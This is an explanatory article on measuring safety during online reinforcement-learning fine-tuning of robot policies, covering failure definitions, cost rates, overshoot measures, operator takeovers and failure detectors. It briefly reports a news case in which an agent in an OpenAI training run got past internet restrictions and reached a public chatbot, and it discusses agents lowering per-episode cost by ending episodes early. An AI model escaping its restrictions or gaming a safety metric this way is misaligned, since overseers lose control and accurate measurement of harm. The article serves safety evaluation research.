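# Measuring safety during online fine-tuning: failure episodes, return and the cost of safe exploration

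## Why an agent that is still learning needs its own safety measurement

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. It finds out what an action does mainly by trying it, so some trials go badly. In a simulator, a bad trial wastes a little computing time. On a factory floor, it can break equipment or injure someone, and the harm remains even if the agent later learns to avoid it. Researchers call the problem of avoiding such harm during learning *safe exploration*. Measuring it requires a record of what happened during training as well as a test of the agent at the end.

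OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced simulated environments for testing safe exploration, uses a factory robot arm as an example. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone standing close. A barrier around the robot can protect people, but such simple physical measures will not always be available for agents that operate under a wider range of conditions.

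### A robot arm and a glass

A robot arm might have to push a drinking glass across a table to a marked spot, with a low wall along one side. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave a real arm a similar task in *Failure-Aware RL*. Many times a second, the controller reads the positions of the gripper and the glass and picks a motion. The rule that turns the arm's observations into motions is its *policy*. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network, and it often produces a probability distribution over motions, from which the controller draws one.

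An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from the start position until the glass arrives, something goes wrong, or time runs out. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, say 1 point for each centimetre the glass moves closer to the spot, −1 for each centimetre it moves away, and 10 more on arrival. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode. If the glass starts 30 cm away and arrives, the return is 40. Average return over many episodes is the usual measure of how well a policy does its task, and training is meant to raise it.

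To raise its return, the agent has to try motions that it does not yet favour. A faster push might work, or contact lower on the glass might keep it from tipping. Trying such motions is called *exploration*, and the common methods rely on randomness. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes the de facto standard, which is to add a random vector to the action at every time step, drawn from a Gaussian distribution independently of the last one. This noise is as likely to push the glass towards the wall as away from it, and it makes real robots shake. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) note that researchers typically choose the scale of the noise in advance and keep it constant throughout training. Soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, includes randomness in the objective. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* explains that training maximises a trade-off between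 expected return and entropy, a measure of how random the policy is.

### From recorded data to live practice

Few people would let an expensive robot arm start learning from random motion. The usual alternative is *offline-to-online* reinforcement learning, which first trains a policy on a fixed dataset, such as recorded demonstrations, and then continues training it on data that the policy collects by acting. This second stage is called *online fine-tuning*. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as an algorithm that starts from a pretrained policy $\pi_0$, interacts with the environment and produces a final policy $\pi_N$ after $N$ iterations. The starting policy need not come from reinforcement learning. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) deals with pretrained policies such as vision-language-action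 models, which learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions through supervised training on a varied dataset.

A pretrained arm that delivers the glass in 70 attempts out of 100 does not move at random, but online fine-tuning makes its actions more random again. During offline training, the algorithm executes no actions. It learns from motions that someone else chose, so nothing breaks if its prediction of what a hard push would do is wrong. During fine-tuning, the agent has to vary its actions to learn anything that the demonstrations lack, and it does so with a real glass in front of the gripper. Li and colleagues trace what they call intervention-requiring failures to this randomness. A person has to fix these failures before training can go on. Examples include a broken object, an item knocked out of reach, or an arm damaged by a collision.

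The data also change. The table, the glass and the physics stay the same, as *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* points out, but the agent moves abruptly from someone else's recorded experience to its own. A small nudge can leave the glass at an angle that no demonstrator produced, where the policy has little data to guide it. Many algorithms also rely on *Q-values*, learned predictions of the return that will follow an action, and these can be far too optimistic about a push that is missing from the dataset. The agent then tries the push because of the error. One remedy is to lower the predicted value of actions that the dataset supports poorly. *Adaptive Replay Buffer for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this conservatism can slow improvement by inhibiting the exploration that fine-tuning is meant to provide.

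### Reward and cost as separate quantities

The simplest way to bring safety into the arm's training would be to subtract points whenever the glass breaks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei raise two objections in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. First, nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that eventually produces a careful policy may still allow any amount of damage during training.

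OpenAI explains constrained reinforcement learning with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

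The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It adds to the reward $r_t$ at each step $t$ a separate *cost* $c_t$. For the arm, $c_t$ could be 1 at a step where the glass breaks or hits the wall, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d .$$

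The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost per episode is at most $d$. A person has to choose $d$, which is called the *cost budget*. If each episode ends at the first costly event, a budget of 0.02 allows one such episode in 50 on average. Limiting the average may be the wrong choice when a single accident could be very bad. Ray and colleagues mention stricter forms, including a limit on the probability of a high total cost and a separate limit for every state. Li and colleagues use a version that covers only the next few steps, which lets them check each action before the robot carries it out.

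The formalism still requires someone to write the cost function. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that the techniques used to learn reward functions from human data can also be used to learn cost functions, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. That seems plausible, though they offer it as a conjecture.

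The formula ranks policies, but a training run passes through a long series of them, most of them worse than the final one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not by itself say how to achieve or evaluate exploration that respects the constraints. Two engineers can agree on the cost function and on $d$ and still disagree about whether a run was safe, if one has tested the final policy and the other has read the training log.

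### Three questions about one training run

People who ask whether fine-tuning "went safely" may be asking whether the final policy is safe, whether the training was safe, or whether performance held up during training. These questions can have different answers. Suppose three teams start from the same pretrained arm, which delivers the glass in 70% of attempts. Each team fine-tunes for 1,000 episodes and then runs 100 test episodes with learning and exploration switched off.

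| Team | Glasses broken in the final test | Glasses broken in training | Success rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary exploration noise | 0 of 100 | 40 | rises from 70% to 95% |
| B, faulty value estimates early on | 0 of 100 | 1 | falls to 15%, then recovers to 90% |
| C, a guard program stops risky pushes | 8 of 100 | 0 | rises from 70% to 90% |

Team A has a good final policy and a bin full of glass. A report that gave only the test result would describe the run as a complete success. Team B's arm spent several hundred episodes halting short of the glass. It was useless for that time, and almost harmless. Team C trained without breaking anything, but the guard stepped in before the agent could learn where a hard push leads, and when the team removed the guard for the test, the policy's own habits showed. (The numbers are invented. Whether a real guard has this effect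 depends on what the algorithm learns from the moments when the guard takes over.)

The field's terms make these cases easy to confuse. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a "catastrophic performance drop" in the online stage, and some papers call the same thing "catastrophic failure". Both terms refer to what happened to team B, a sharp fall in success soon after fine-tuning begins, which can happen without anything breaking. *Early performance collapse* is a clearer name for it. Some research also treats any loss of return during learning as a safety violation. Ray and colleagues reject that definition because it confuses how well the agent does its task with how much harm it does. They seem right, because by that standard team A's run, with its steadily rising success rate, would count as the safe one and team B's as the dangerous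 one.

Early collapse is still relevant to safety, because a robot arm whose value estimates have gone wrong may well start hitting things. A collapse is a reason to check the failure log, though it cannot replace the log.

### The policy that explores and the policy that takes the test

Training and test results can differ even when the network's weights are the same, because researchers often score progress by running the current policy separately with exploration noise off. For example, the soft actor-critic code in the documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement learning library, trains the agent and then runs it with deterministic actions. The *exploring policy*, which collects the training data, can therefore move the arm differently from the *test policy*, which produces the score.

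A rough calculation illustrates how much exploration noise can raise the failure rate. Suppose the quickest route takes the glass along the wall for 20 steps at a distance of 2 cm. In the test, without noise, the arm follows the route exactly and never touches the wall. In training, the same network runs with exploration noise, which shifts the glass sideways at each step by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The chance of a shift of 2 cm or more towards the wall is about 2.3% per step, so the chance of at least one collision in 20 steps is $1-0.977^{20}$, or about 37%. This figure is only an illustration, because real noise can add up over several steps and a controller will correct some of it.

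The choice of learning algorithm also affects this gap. In a classic exercise, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. With probability 0.1, it picks its next move at random. The Q-learning algorithm estimates values as though the agent will choose the best action from the next step on. It learns the shortest path, right along the cliff, and the random moves occasionally make the agent fall off. The Sarsa algorithm includes the random moves in its estimates, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. When the random moves are switched off, Q-learning never falls and its shorter path scores higher. An evaluator who saw only these noise-free tests would therefore prefer Q-learning, even though it fell more often during training.

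Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training over all of the agent's actual experience, rather than only in separate test runs. They use the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps.

### Training outside the simulator

For a long time the distinction had little practical importance, because most of the successes of reinforcement learning came from simulators, where an agent that breaks forty glasses only has to be reset forty times. In 2019 Ray and colleagues predicted a shift towards training in the real world, because complicated settings, especially those involving people, are hard to simulate.

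That shift is under way in robotics. Li and colleagues fine-tuned policies on a physical Franka Emika Panda arm in three tasks: pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, pushing while avoiding a moving obstacle, and a form of soccer with a boundary. On such hardware, a failure that requires intervention stops training until someone clears the table or repairs the arm. The number of failures therefore affects how much a run costs and how long it takes, apart from any risk to people nearby.

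The concern now extends to software agents. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

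The measurement problem is the same for a language-model agent as for a robot. The event took place during training, so even a thorough safety test of the finished model would not have counted it.

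## Deciding what counts as a failure and recording it

A broken glass is clearly a failure, but most of what goes wrong on a table is harder to classify. The glass may tap the wall and slide on unharmed, or tip over without breaking. Evaluators have to decide before training which of these events count as failures, because once they have the results, they can too easily choose the definition that makes the run look good.

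### Forbidden, irreversible or in need of a person

Ray and colleagues review several competing definitions of "safe" from earlier research. In the simplest, people label states of the environment as safe or unsafe, and an agent is safe if it never enters an unsafe one. For example, "glass touching the wall" could be labeled unsafe. A contact sensor can check for this automatically, and two teams with the same list of unsafe states will count the same events. But the rule counts contact even when it causes no damage, and it leaves out anything that isn't on the list.

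Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a definition in 2012 that needs no list. As Ray and colleagues describe it, an agent is safe if it can always get back to every state it has been in, and can therefore undo every mistake. This requirement is called ergodicity. An arm that nudges the glass off course can reverse the mistake, but one that breaks the glass can't. Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a good rule of thumb for some robots, but they object that it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, an arm that cracks eggs or glues handles onto cups can't undo its work. The definition can also miss harm, because a robot that bruises a worker may still be able to return to every position it has been in.

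*Failure-Aware RL* defines a failure as an event that requires someone to intervene. A glass pushed out of reach counts because training stops until someone fetches it, whereas a cracked egg needs no repair. FailureBench, the paper's accompanying benchmark, implements this definition as four failure rules. A weakness of the definition is that the count depends on how the laboratory is set up. If a team puts a rim around the table so that no glass can fall off, the count drops even if the policy pushes the glasses in the same way as before.

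The definitions disagree even about small accidents. In the table below, the only forbidden state is contact between glass and wall.

| What happens | Forbidden state? | Irreversible for the arm? | Needs a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glass taps the wall and slides on | yes | no | no |
| The glass tips over and the arm cannot right it | no | yes | yes |
| The rim chips on the wall, and training continues | yes | yes | no |
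| The arm presses the glass onto an adhesive pad, as instructed | no | yes | no |

For a real robot arm, the best main definition of a failure is probably an episode in which a person has to intervene, since this reflects the time and repairs that failures require. The definition should also include a short list of forbidden contacts, so that damage such as a chipped rim is counted even when nobody has to step in.

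None of these definitions includes simply failing to finish the task. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, do use "failure" in that sense. Their benchmark collects the errors of one robot policy in simulation, and an attempt fails if the policy has not succeeded within 1.5 times the average length of a demonstration. Of 8,526 attempts without a simulator fault or an unstable start, 2,017 failed by this rule, or 24%. Another 1,017 succeeded only after 1.1 times the average length. A cutoff at that point would have raised the share to 36% without any change in what the robot did. (The team ran more attempts on some tasks than on others, so neither figure is a general failure rate for the policy.)

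A count of unfinished tasks is also a poor measure of harm. An annotator labeled each of 629 selected failures by its main event. Collisions accounted for 94 and dropped objects for 37, together 21%. Most of the rest were wrong placements or wrong objects. An evaluator who used this count as a safety measure would mostly be counting misplaced books and mugs, and an early performance collapse would look like a sharp rise in accidents. The count would also miss collisions in attempts that ended in success.

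### Episodes, events or time steps

Suppose the glass taps the wall for an instant, moves away, and later gets stuck against it for 1.5 seconds. At 20 control steps per second, this could count as one failure episode, two failure events or 31 costly steps.

Counting the episodes that contain a failure suits accidents that stop the work, such as a broken glass that has to be cleaned up. It hides repeated failures, because an episode with one tap counts the same as an episode with twenty. The percentage of episodes with a failure also depends on episode length, and usually falls when a team divides the same hour of practice into shorter episodes.

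Counting events shows the repetition but requires a rule for where one event ends and the next begins, because a glass rattling against the wall can touch it ten times in a second. The team might count contacts less than half a second apart as one event, and it should also set that interval before training.

Ray and colleagues recommend a cost rate that uses steps as its unit. Counting steps captures how long a contact lasts, but the count depends on the controller's step rate. A one-second contact counts as 20 steps on a controller running at 20 steps per second, and as 50 on one running at 50 steps per second. A long, gentle contact also counts for more than a single hard blow, unless the cost includes force.

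A total over steps also leaves out how the costly steps cluster. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) draw two paths past a forbidden zone with similar total costs. On one path the agent spends eight steps in a row inside the zone, and on the other never more than three. They propose a measure called "expected maximum consecutive cost steps" (EMCC). It divides the longest unbroken run of costly steps in an episode by the length of the episode, takes the highest value in each batch of training episodes, and averages over batches. In one simulated navigation task, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 over training, but in the last third of training EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. Clustering matters when harm builds up over time, as when a motor overheats, rather than happening in a single step, as when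 a glass breaks.

It is best to record every unsafe step with its time, the kind of event and, where a sensor exists, the force. Researchers can still count failure episodes from this log later, and they keep the details of each step that a list of failed episodes would lose.

### When a failure ends the episode

When a failure occurs, the environment can end the episode, let it continue, or block the action. Eckel and colleagues' simulated task Circle2D includes all three options. At its easiest level, the simulator blocks any move into the forbidden zone and records a cost of 1. At the harder levels, the agent can enter the zone and incurs a cost for each step inside. An optional setting, off by default, resets the environment as soon as a cost occurs. This limits each episode to at most one step with a cost, so results with and without the reset are not comparable.

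Ending episodes also creates a loophole if the budget applies to cost per episode. An arm that touches the wall on one step in ten has a cost of 10 over a 100-step episode, well over a budget of 2. A second arm touches the wall just as often but knocks the glass off the table at the tenth step, which ends the episode. Its cost is 1, so it is within budget. In 1,000 steps, the first arm completes 10 episodes and the second 100. Both accumulate a cost of 100, but the second also drops 100 glasses. If the cost function covers only the wall, training can favour knocking the glass off early, provided that the agent does not lose too much reward by doing so.

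Eckel and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that incurs a cost when it moves too fast. The simulator can end an episode early, for instance when the robot falls. During the first third of training, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than another, SAC-LB, but its episodes were also much shorter. SAC-LB had the lower EMCC, at 0.76 compared with 0.85 for TRPO-Lag, and Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely in that phase.

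The experiment shows that short episodes can make an agent look safe, but not that the agent learned to end them early. Eckel and colleagues write only that agents "might learn to terminate early", and a hopper near the start of training falls over without having learned to. Their verdict in favour of SAC-LB is also weakly supported. They trained each algorithm only three times, and the two scores are not quite comparable, because TRPO-Lag's score takes the worst of ten episodes in each batch, while each SAC-LB batch held only one. Over all of training, TRPO-Lag had the lower cost rate, 0.17 against 0.73 for SAC-LB.

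An agent can lower its cost per episode by ending episodes early. An evaluator can largely prevent this by counting whatever ends an episode early as an event with its own cost. Either way, the evaluator should report episode length and the number of resets alongside the cost, because if cost per episode falls while resets rise, the agent has probably not become more careful.

### When a person steps in first

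On a real robot, someone usually stands by, ready to intervene. If that person stops the arm before it pushes a glass off the table, nothing breaks, and a log of breakages has no entry for the episode. A run with an alert operator can therefore look safer than a run with a better policy and a less alert operator.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, fine-tuned a two-armed robot on tasks such as putting a marker into a soft pouch and zipping it shut. In each round the robot made 100 attempts. In about half of the attempts that were failing, an operator took over and completed the task. The team recorded the others as unassisted failures. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 36% of separate tests on the pouch task. If it did equally well in a training round, the same 100 attempts could produce any of these records:

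| Treatment of takeovers | Successes | Failures | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only the final outcome | 68 | 32 | not recorded |
| Count each takeover as a failure | 36 | 64 | not separate |
| Log takeovers separately | 36 | 32 | 32 |

With more operators, the first row could reach 100 successes even if the policy didn't improve. The second row fairly reflects the policy's skill, but if failure means breakage, it counts glasses that never broke as failures. Only the third row records what happened separately from what a person prevented.

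If an episode ends well because a person rescued it, a learning algorithm that credits the whole episode will reinforce the mistake that made the rescue necessary. Fang and colleagues therefore split each episode at the takeovers and apply the success or failure label only to the policy's stretch after the last one. This makes sense for training, but a safety log should emphasize the stretch before the takeover, where the trouble began. Fang and colleagues also count a training window as an intervention only if a human controls at least 10 of its 50 steps, whereas a safety log should include even a half-second takeover. The method relies on accurate takeover boundaries, as they acknowledge, so the controller itself should log each change of control.

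When an operator takes over, the team cannot know what the robot would have done alone. Suppose a run of 1,000 episodes has 4 with a breakage and 12 others with a takeover. Without the operator, between 4 and 16 of those episodes would have had a breakage. The team can report that range but cannot narrow it much without knowing how readily the operator took over. This is a good reason to write down in advance when the operator should step in, and to use the same operators for every run being compared.

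In a simulator, the uncertainty disappears. For FailPoint-X, the policy first ran without help until it failed. The annotator then marked an interval around the failure, from the earliest frame at which it might have begun to a frame by which it had certainly happened. The software restored the simulator to ten randomly chosen moments within that interval, and a person took over from each. These were not live interventions, and the operator did not choose their timing. Marking an interval is still worth doing on real robots, because people can seldom identify the exact frame at which a push went wrong.

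The takeover records are just as useful because they cover all 2,823 attempts, including those in which the operator gave up, and give the reason each one ended. Leaving aside 24 attempts on failures that the team later replaced, 2,471 ended in success, 309 in a stop by the operator, 4 at the time limit and 15 in a simulator fault. Excluding simulator faults, the human success rate is 88.8% if stops count as failures and 99.8% if they are left out. If the log had included only successful rescues, readers could not have seen how much the rate depends on that choice. The operator also discarded 71 of the successes without a criterion fixed beforehand.

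For each takeover on a real robot, the log should include the steps at which control switched, the reason, any failure that had already occurred, and how the episode ended. Equipment faults need their own category, because a team that drops them without reporting it may be excluding the hardest collisions.

### Who applies the labels

A simulator can check a written rule at every step. A real robot may have a contact sensor, but a person or a program still has to decide whether, for example, a glass is cracked. People can make that judgment, but they are slow and sometimes disagree with automatic rules. In FailPoint-X, the annotator examined 753 attempts that the time limit rule had marked as failures and did not confirm a failure in at least 45 of them, labeling 26 "no failure" and 19 "uncertain". One person made all the annotations, so we don't know how often a second annotator would have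 agreed.

Many teams now use a vision-language model to judge from a video and the written instruction whether an attempt failed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, for which guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. The five models built specifically to detect robot failures scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and two of them answered "failure" almost regardless of the video.

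Average scores hide differences between kinds of task. Navasardyan and colleagues found the models reliable when the outcome depends on which object moved, but close to guessing when it depends on contact, as it would under a rule about a glass touching a wall. No model scored above 0.60 on precise assembly tasks. Cropping the video to the decisive region raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by only 2.3 points, though that model dates from 2025 and newer ones may do better. FailBench tests whether the robot completed the task, and an arm can deliver the glass after hitting the wall on the way. A safety log would have to record that contact, which is harder to judge than task completion.

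Even a much better detector distorts a count when failures are rare. Suppose that it catches 90% of failure episodes (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90% of the harmless ones (its *specificity*), and that the true failure rate is 5%. In 1,000 episodes there are 50 failures, of which it flags 45. There are also 950 harmless episodes, of which it flags 95. It reports 140 failures, or 14%, and two-thirds of its alarms are false. In general, with true rate $p$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the reported rate is

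$$q = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p).$$

The distortion also shrinks the reported differences between runs. If a safer method halves the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only from 14% to 12%. With sensitivity and specificity both at 77%, the detector would report a true rate of 5% as about 26%.

One can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

With the figures above, a reported failure rate of 14% corrects to 5%. The corrected rate is sensitive to the specificity. If the specificity is 88%, the same 14% corresponds to a true rate of 2.6%, and if it is 92%, to 7.3%. Checking 200 harmless episodes by hand would still leave a standard error of about two percentage points in the specificity. The error rates may also change during training, as the policy starts to make different mistakes.

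It is better to use the detector to decide which episodes a person watches. In the example, someone would review 140 recordings instead of 1,000 and find 45 of the 50 failures. Reviewing a random sample of the other 860 would give some idea of how many failures the detector missed, but the sample would have to be large because only five of those recordings contain failures.

Models can also miss failures. Navasardyan and colleagues report a bias towards predicting success when the evidence is ambiguous, although they established the mechanism in only one model, Gemma-4-31B-it. In the main test, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 40% of the failures in a source made up of 30 scripted failures. A team therefore has to measure both kinds of error on its own robot and with its own definition of failure, since it can't tell from a published average whether its failure count is too high or too low.

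### Failures that nobody defined

Accurate labels do not help if the definition of failure leaves out a harmful event. Suppose the team forbids contact with the wall, and the agent learns to avoid it by pressing the glass down hard and dragging it, which scratches the table. The count of wall contacts falls to zero. If the same rule defines both the training cost and the safety measure, both miss the scratching, and training may even encourage it.

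This is the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour, applied to measurement. Ray and colleagues concede that hand-written specifications can fail by leaving out unsafe behaviour or by accidentally encouraging it. They point out that a cost function can be learned from human judgments, and they also argue that separating what an agent should do from what it must not do gives the learning algorithm useful information about the structure of the problem. Algorithms that exploit such structure tend to need less data because they search a narrower set of solutions. Ray and colleagues conjecture that this will make safety requirements easier to learn.

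Learning a cost function from human judgments is reasonable for training, but it helps less with measurement, because the learned function makes labelling errors and people can judge only the harm they notice. Adding an "other" category is an easy precaution. FailPoint-X had one, but its annotator never used it in 629 failures. Either the seven other labels covered every failure, or the annotator made each case fit one of them.

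A team can also keep recordings of every run and ask someone who has not read the failure rules to watch a random sample of the episodes that passed. If that person notices scratches that the rules don't cover, the team can add them to the definition and recount the failures in every run.

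## Computing safety measures from a training log

A log with a row for every step is too long to read, so evaluators reduce it to a few summary measures. Each measure leaves out information, and two sensible measures can rank the same pair of runs in opposite orders.

Suppose a log covers $K$ episodes, and episode $k$ lasts $\ell_k$ steps. The cost $c_{k,t}$ of step $t$ in episode $k$ is 1 if the glass touches the wall and 0 otherwise. The episode's cost is $C_k=\sum_t c_{k,t}$, and the run has $N=\sum_k \ell_k$ steps. Safety measures should weight all steps equally because a late collision does as much damage as an early one, even though many learning algorithms give less weight to later steps.

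Two invented runs of the glass-pushing arm each have ten episodes of 100 steps, at 20 steps per second, and a budget $d$ of 5 costly steps per episode. In run A, the arm presses the glass against the wall for 40 steps in a row during one episode, and the other nine episodes have no costly steps. In run B, the glass taps the wall on 4 separate steps in every episode. Both runs have 40 costly steps out of 1,000.

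### Failure episodes and the cost rate

The failure-episode count is

$$F=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[\text{episode } k \text{ contains a failure}],$$

and the failure rate is $F/K$. If any contact with the wall is a failure, run A has 1 failure episode and run B has 10. If only an episode over the budget is a failure, run A still has 1 but run B has none. The choice of definition decides which run looks safer.

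Ray and colleagues cite three papers from before Safety Gym that counted how often an agent entered an undesired state during training. Other researchers compared graphs of expected cost by eye and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes. A count is easier to check than a visual comparison. It needs only a yes or no for each episode, so a laboratory without contact sensors can take it from the repair record, but it leaves out how long a contact lasted and how hard it was.

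In the same notation, Ray and colleagues' cost rate is

$$\rho_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell_k}c_{k,t}.$$

The cost rate is $40/1000=0.04$ for both runs. When costs are 0 or 1, it is the share of steps that were unsafe. It suits small harms that add up over time, such as wear on the gripper's pads.

Ray and colleagues call this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial" but give several reasons for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events happened. Dividing by the number of steps allows a rough comparison between runs of different lengths. The rate can also be checked against the budget. If episodes last $\bar\ell$ steps on average, the average cost per episode is within the budget when $\rho_c\,\bar\ell\le d$. Here $0.04\times100=4$, so both runs pass, although one episode of run A had a cost of eight times the budget.

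Extending a run can lower its cost rate without undoing harm done early in training. If run A continued for another 9,000 clean steps, its cost rate would fall from 0.04 to 0.004, but the glass would still have spent two seconds against the wall. Reports should therefore give the total cost alongside the rate. Computing the rate separately for each third of training also helps. For the extended run, it would be 0.012 in the first third and zero afterwards.

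Cost rates from different tasks are hard to compare because some tasks contain more hazards. Ray and colleagues divide each rate by the one that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, reaches on the same task. Averaged over 18 tasks, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for cost scored 0.245, about a quarter of ordinary PPO's rate. This method works in a simulator, but running ordinary PPO on a real arm to measure the baseline would mean letting the arm break glasses.

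Safety Gym records a separate cost for each kind of unsafe contact, but its experiments use a single merged signal that is 1 whenever anything unsafe happens. A step on which the arm hits both the wall and a bystander therefore adds only 1 to the total. If the log has a separate column for each kind of contact, both are counted, and the team can still merge the columns later.

### Cost above the budget

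Some harms begin only above a tolerated level. For these, an evaluator can ask how far each episode went over the budget. The simplest answer is a signed average, expressed as a fraction of the budget:

$$V_{\text{signed}}=\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k-d).$$

Run A is 35 over budget in one episode and 5 under in each of the other nine, for a total of −10. Run B is 1 under in all ten, also totalling −10. Both have a signed average of −0.2. When all episodes have the same length, the signed average is the cost rate in other units, so it cannot distinguish two runs with the same cost rate.

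The remedy is to keep only the positive part of each difference. Writing $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0,

$$V_{+}=\frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{k=1}^{K}[C_k-d]_+ .$$

Run A now scores $35/(10\times5)=0.7$, and run B scores 0. The nine clean episodes no longer cancel the bad one.

In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) call the sum of positive parts "strong" violation. They argue for it with cases in which staying within a limit at one time does not offset the harm of exceeding it at another. In a power grid, repeated excursions above a limit add mechanical or thermal stress. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may cause irreversible injury, and a light dose in one operation does not undo an overdose in another. When there are several limits, Zuo, Wang and He add up the overshoot for each one and report the largest total.

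The distinction also matters because training often oscillates. An algorithm that adjusts its penalty for cost can swing between careless and overcautious policies. If episode costs alternate between 0 and 10 with a budget of 5, the signed average is 0 and the cost rate matches that of a steady cost of 5, but the positive part gives 0.5. Ray and colleagues cite such oscillation as a weakness of the cost rate. A theoretical guarantee that violation stays small can bound either version, so it is worth checking which.

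A benchmark paper uses the positive part as a practical measure. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, define *cumulative violation* for training between steps $T_0$ and $T_1$ as

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's measured cost per episode after $t$ steps. With equally long episodes and one measurement for each, this reduces to $V_+$. A value of 0 means that no measurement was over budget, and 0.5 means that the overshoot, averaged over training, was half the budget. That average need not describe a typical episode. Run A's 0.7 comes entirely from one. On a CRAX task with a simulated humanoid, three of the four methods compared went over budget during training although all four finished within it.

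Dividing the excess cost by the budget makes scores comparable across tasks with ordinary budgets, but it fails when the budget is zero and gives huge numbers when the budget is very small. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained simulated cars with a budget of 0.01 and a cost of 10 for a collision. An episode with one collision therefore exceeds the budget by 999 times its value. Counting the events, as they did, is clearer in such cases.

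Chance can make a policy appear to violate a constraint that it satisfies. The budget $d$ limits *expected* cost, so a policy that has a cost of 40 in one episode out of ten, and no cost otherwise, satisfies the constraint with an expected cost of 4. Yet applying the positive part to single episodes gives an average violation of 0.7. If the team instead averages cost over all ten episodes of run A before comparing it with the budget, the violation is 0. If it averages 128 test episodes for each measurement, the number that Tomilin and colleagues use for final policies, the same policy will have an average violation of about 0.02, because some averages exceed 5 by chance.

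Single episodes are the right unit if one very bad episode does harm that good ones cannot repair, while averages are right for judging whether a policy meets its expected-cost constraint. Either way, the evaluator has to report how many episodes went into each comparison.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count cost within the budget. Cumulative violation leaves out all 40 of run B's taps. Ray and colleagues prefer a measure that includes all costs, arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. The choice depends largely on where the budget came from. If an engineer set it at 5 because the glass tolerates five light taps, run B did no harm. If the team chose 5 because it did not expect the agent to manage 0, each tap still does damage, and a cumulative violation of zero is misleading unless the cost rate is reported with it.

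### The longest stretch of unsafe steps

Run A's most striking feature is that its 40 costly steps came without a break. EMCC, the measure that Eckel and colleagues propose, depends on such stretches. Let $m_k$ be the longest unbroken run of costly steps in episode $k$, and let $D$ be a batch of episodes collected between updates of the policy. Then

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{k\in D}\frac{m_k}{\ell_k},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{MCC}_D\big].$$

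Eckel and colleagues compute the score separately for the first, middle and last third of training, because most exploration usually happens early and calm behaviour later should not dilute it. Within each third, they average only the worst share $\alpha$ of the batch values, an approach that statisticians call conditional value-at-risk. With 200 batches in a third and $\alpha=0.1$, the score is the average of the worst 20:

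$$\text{EMCC}^{\alpha}_{\beta}=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{MCC}_D \,\big|\, \text{MCC}_D\ge q_{1-\alpha}\big].$$

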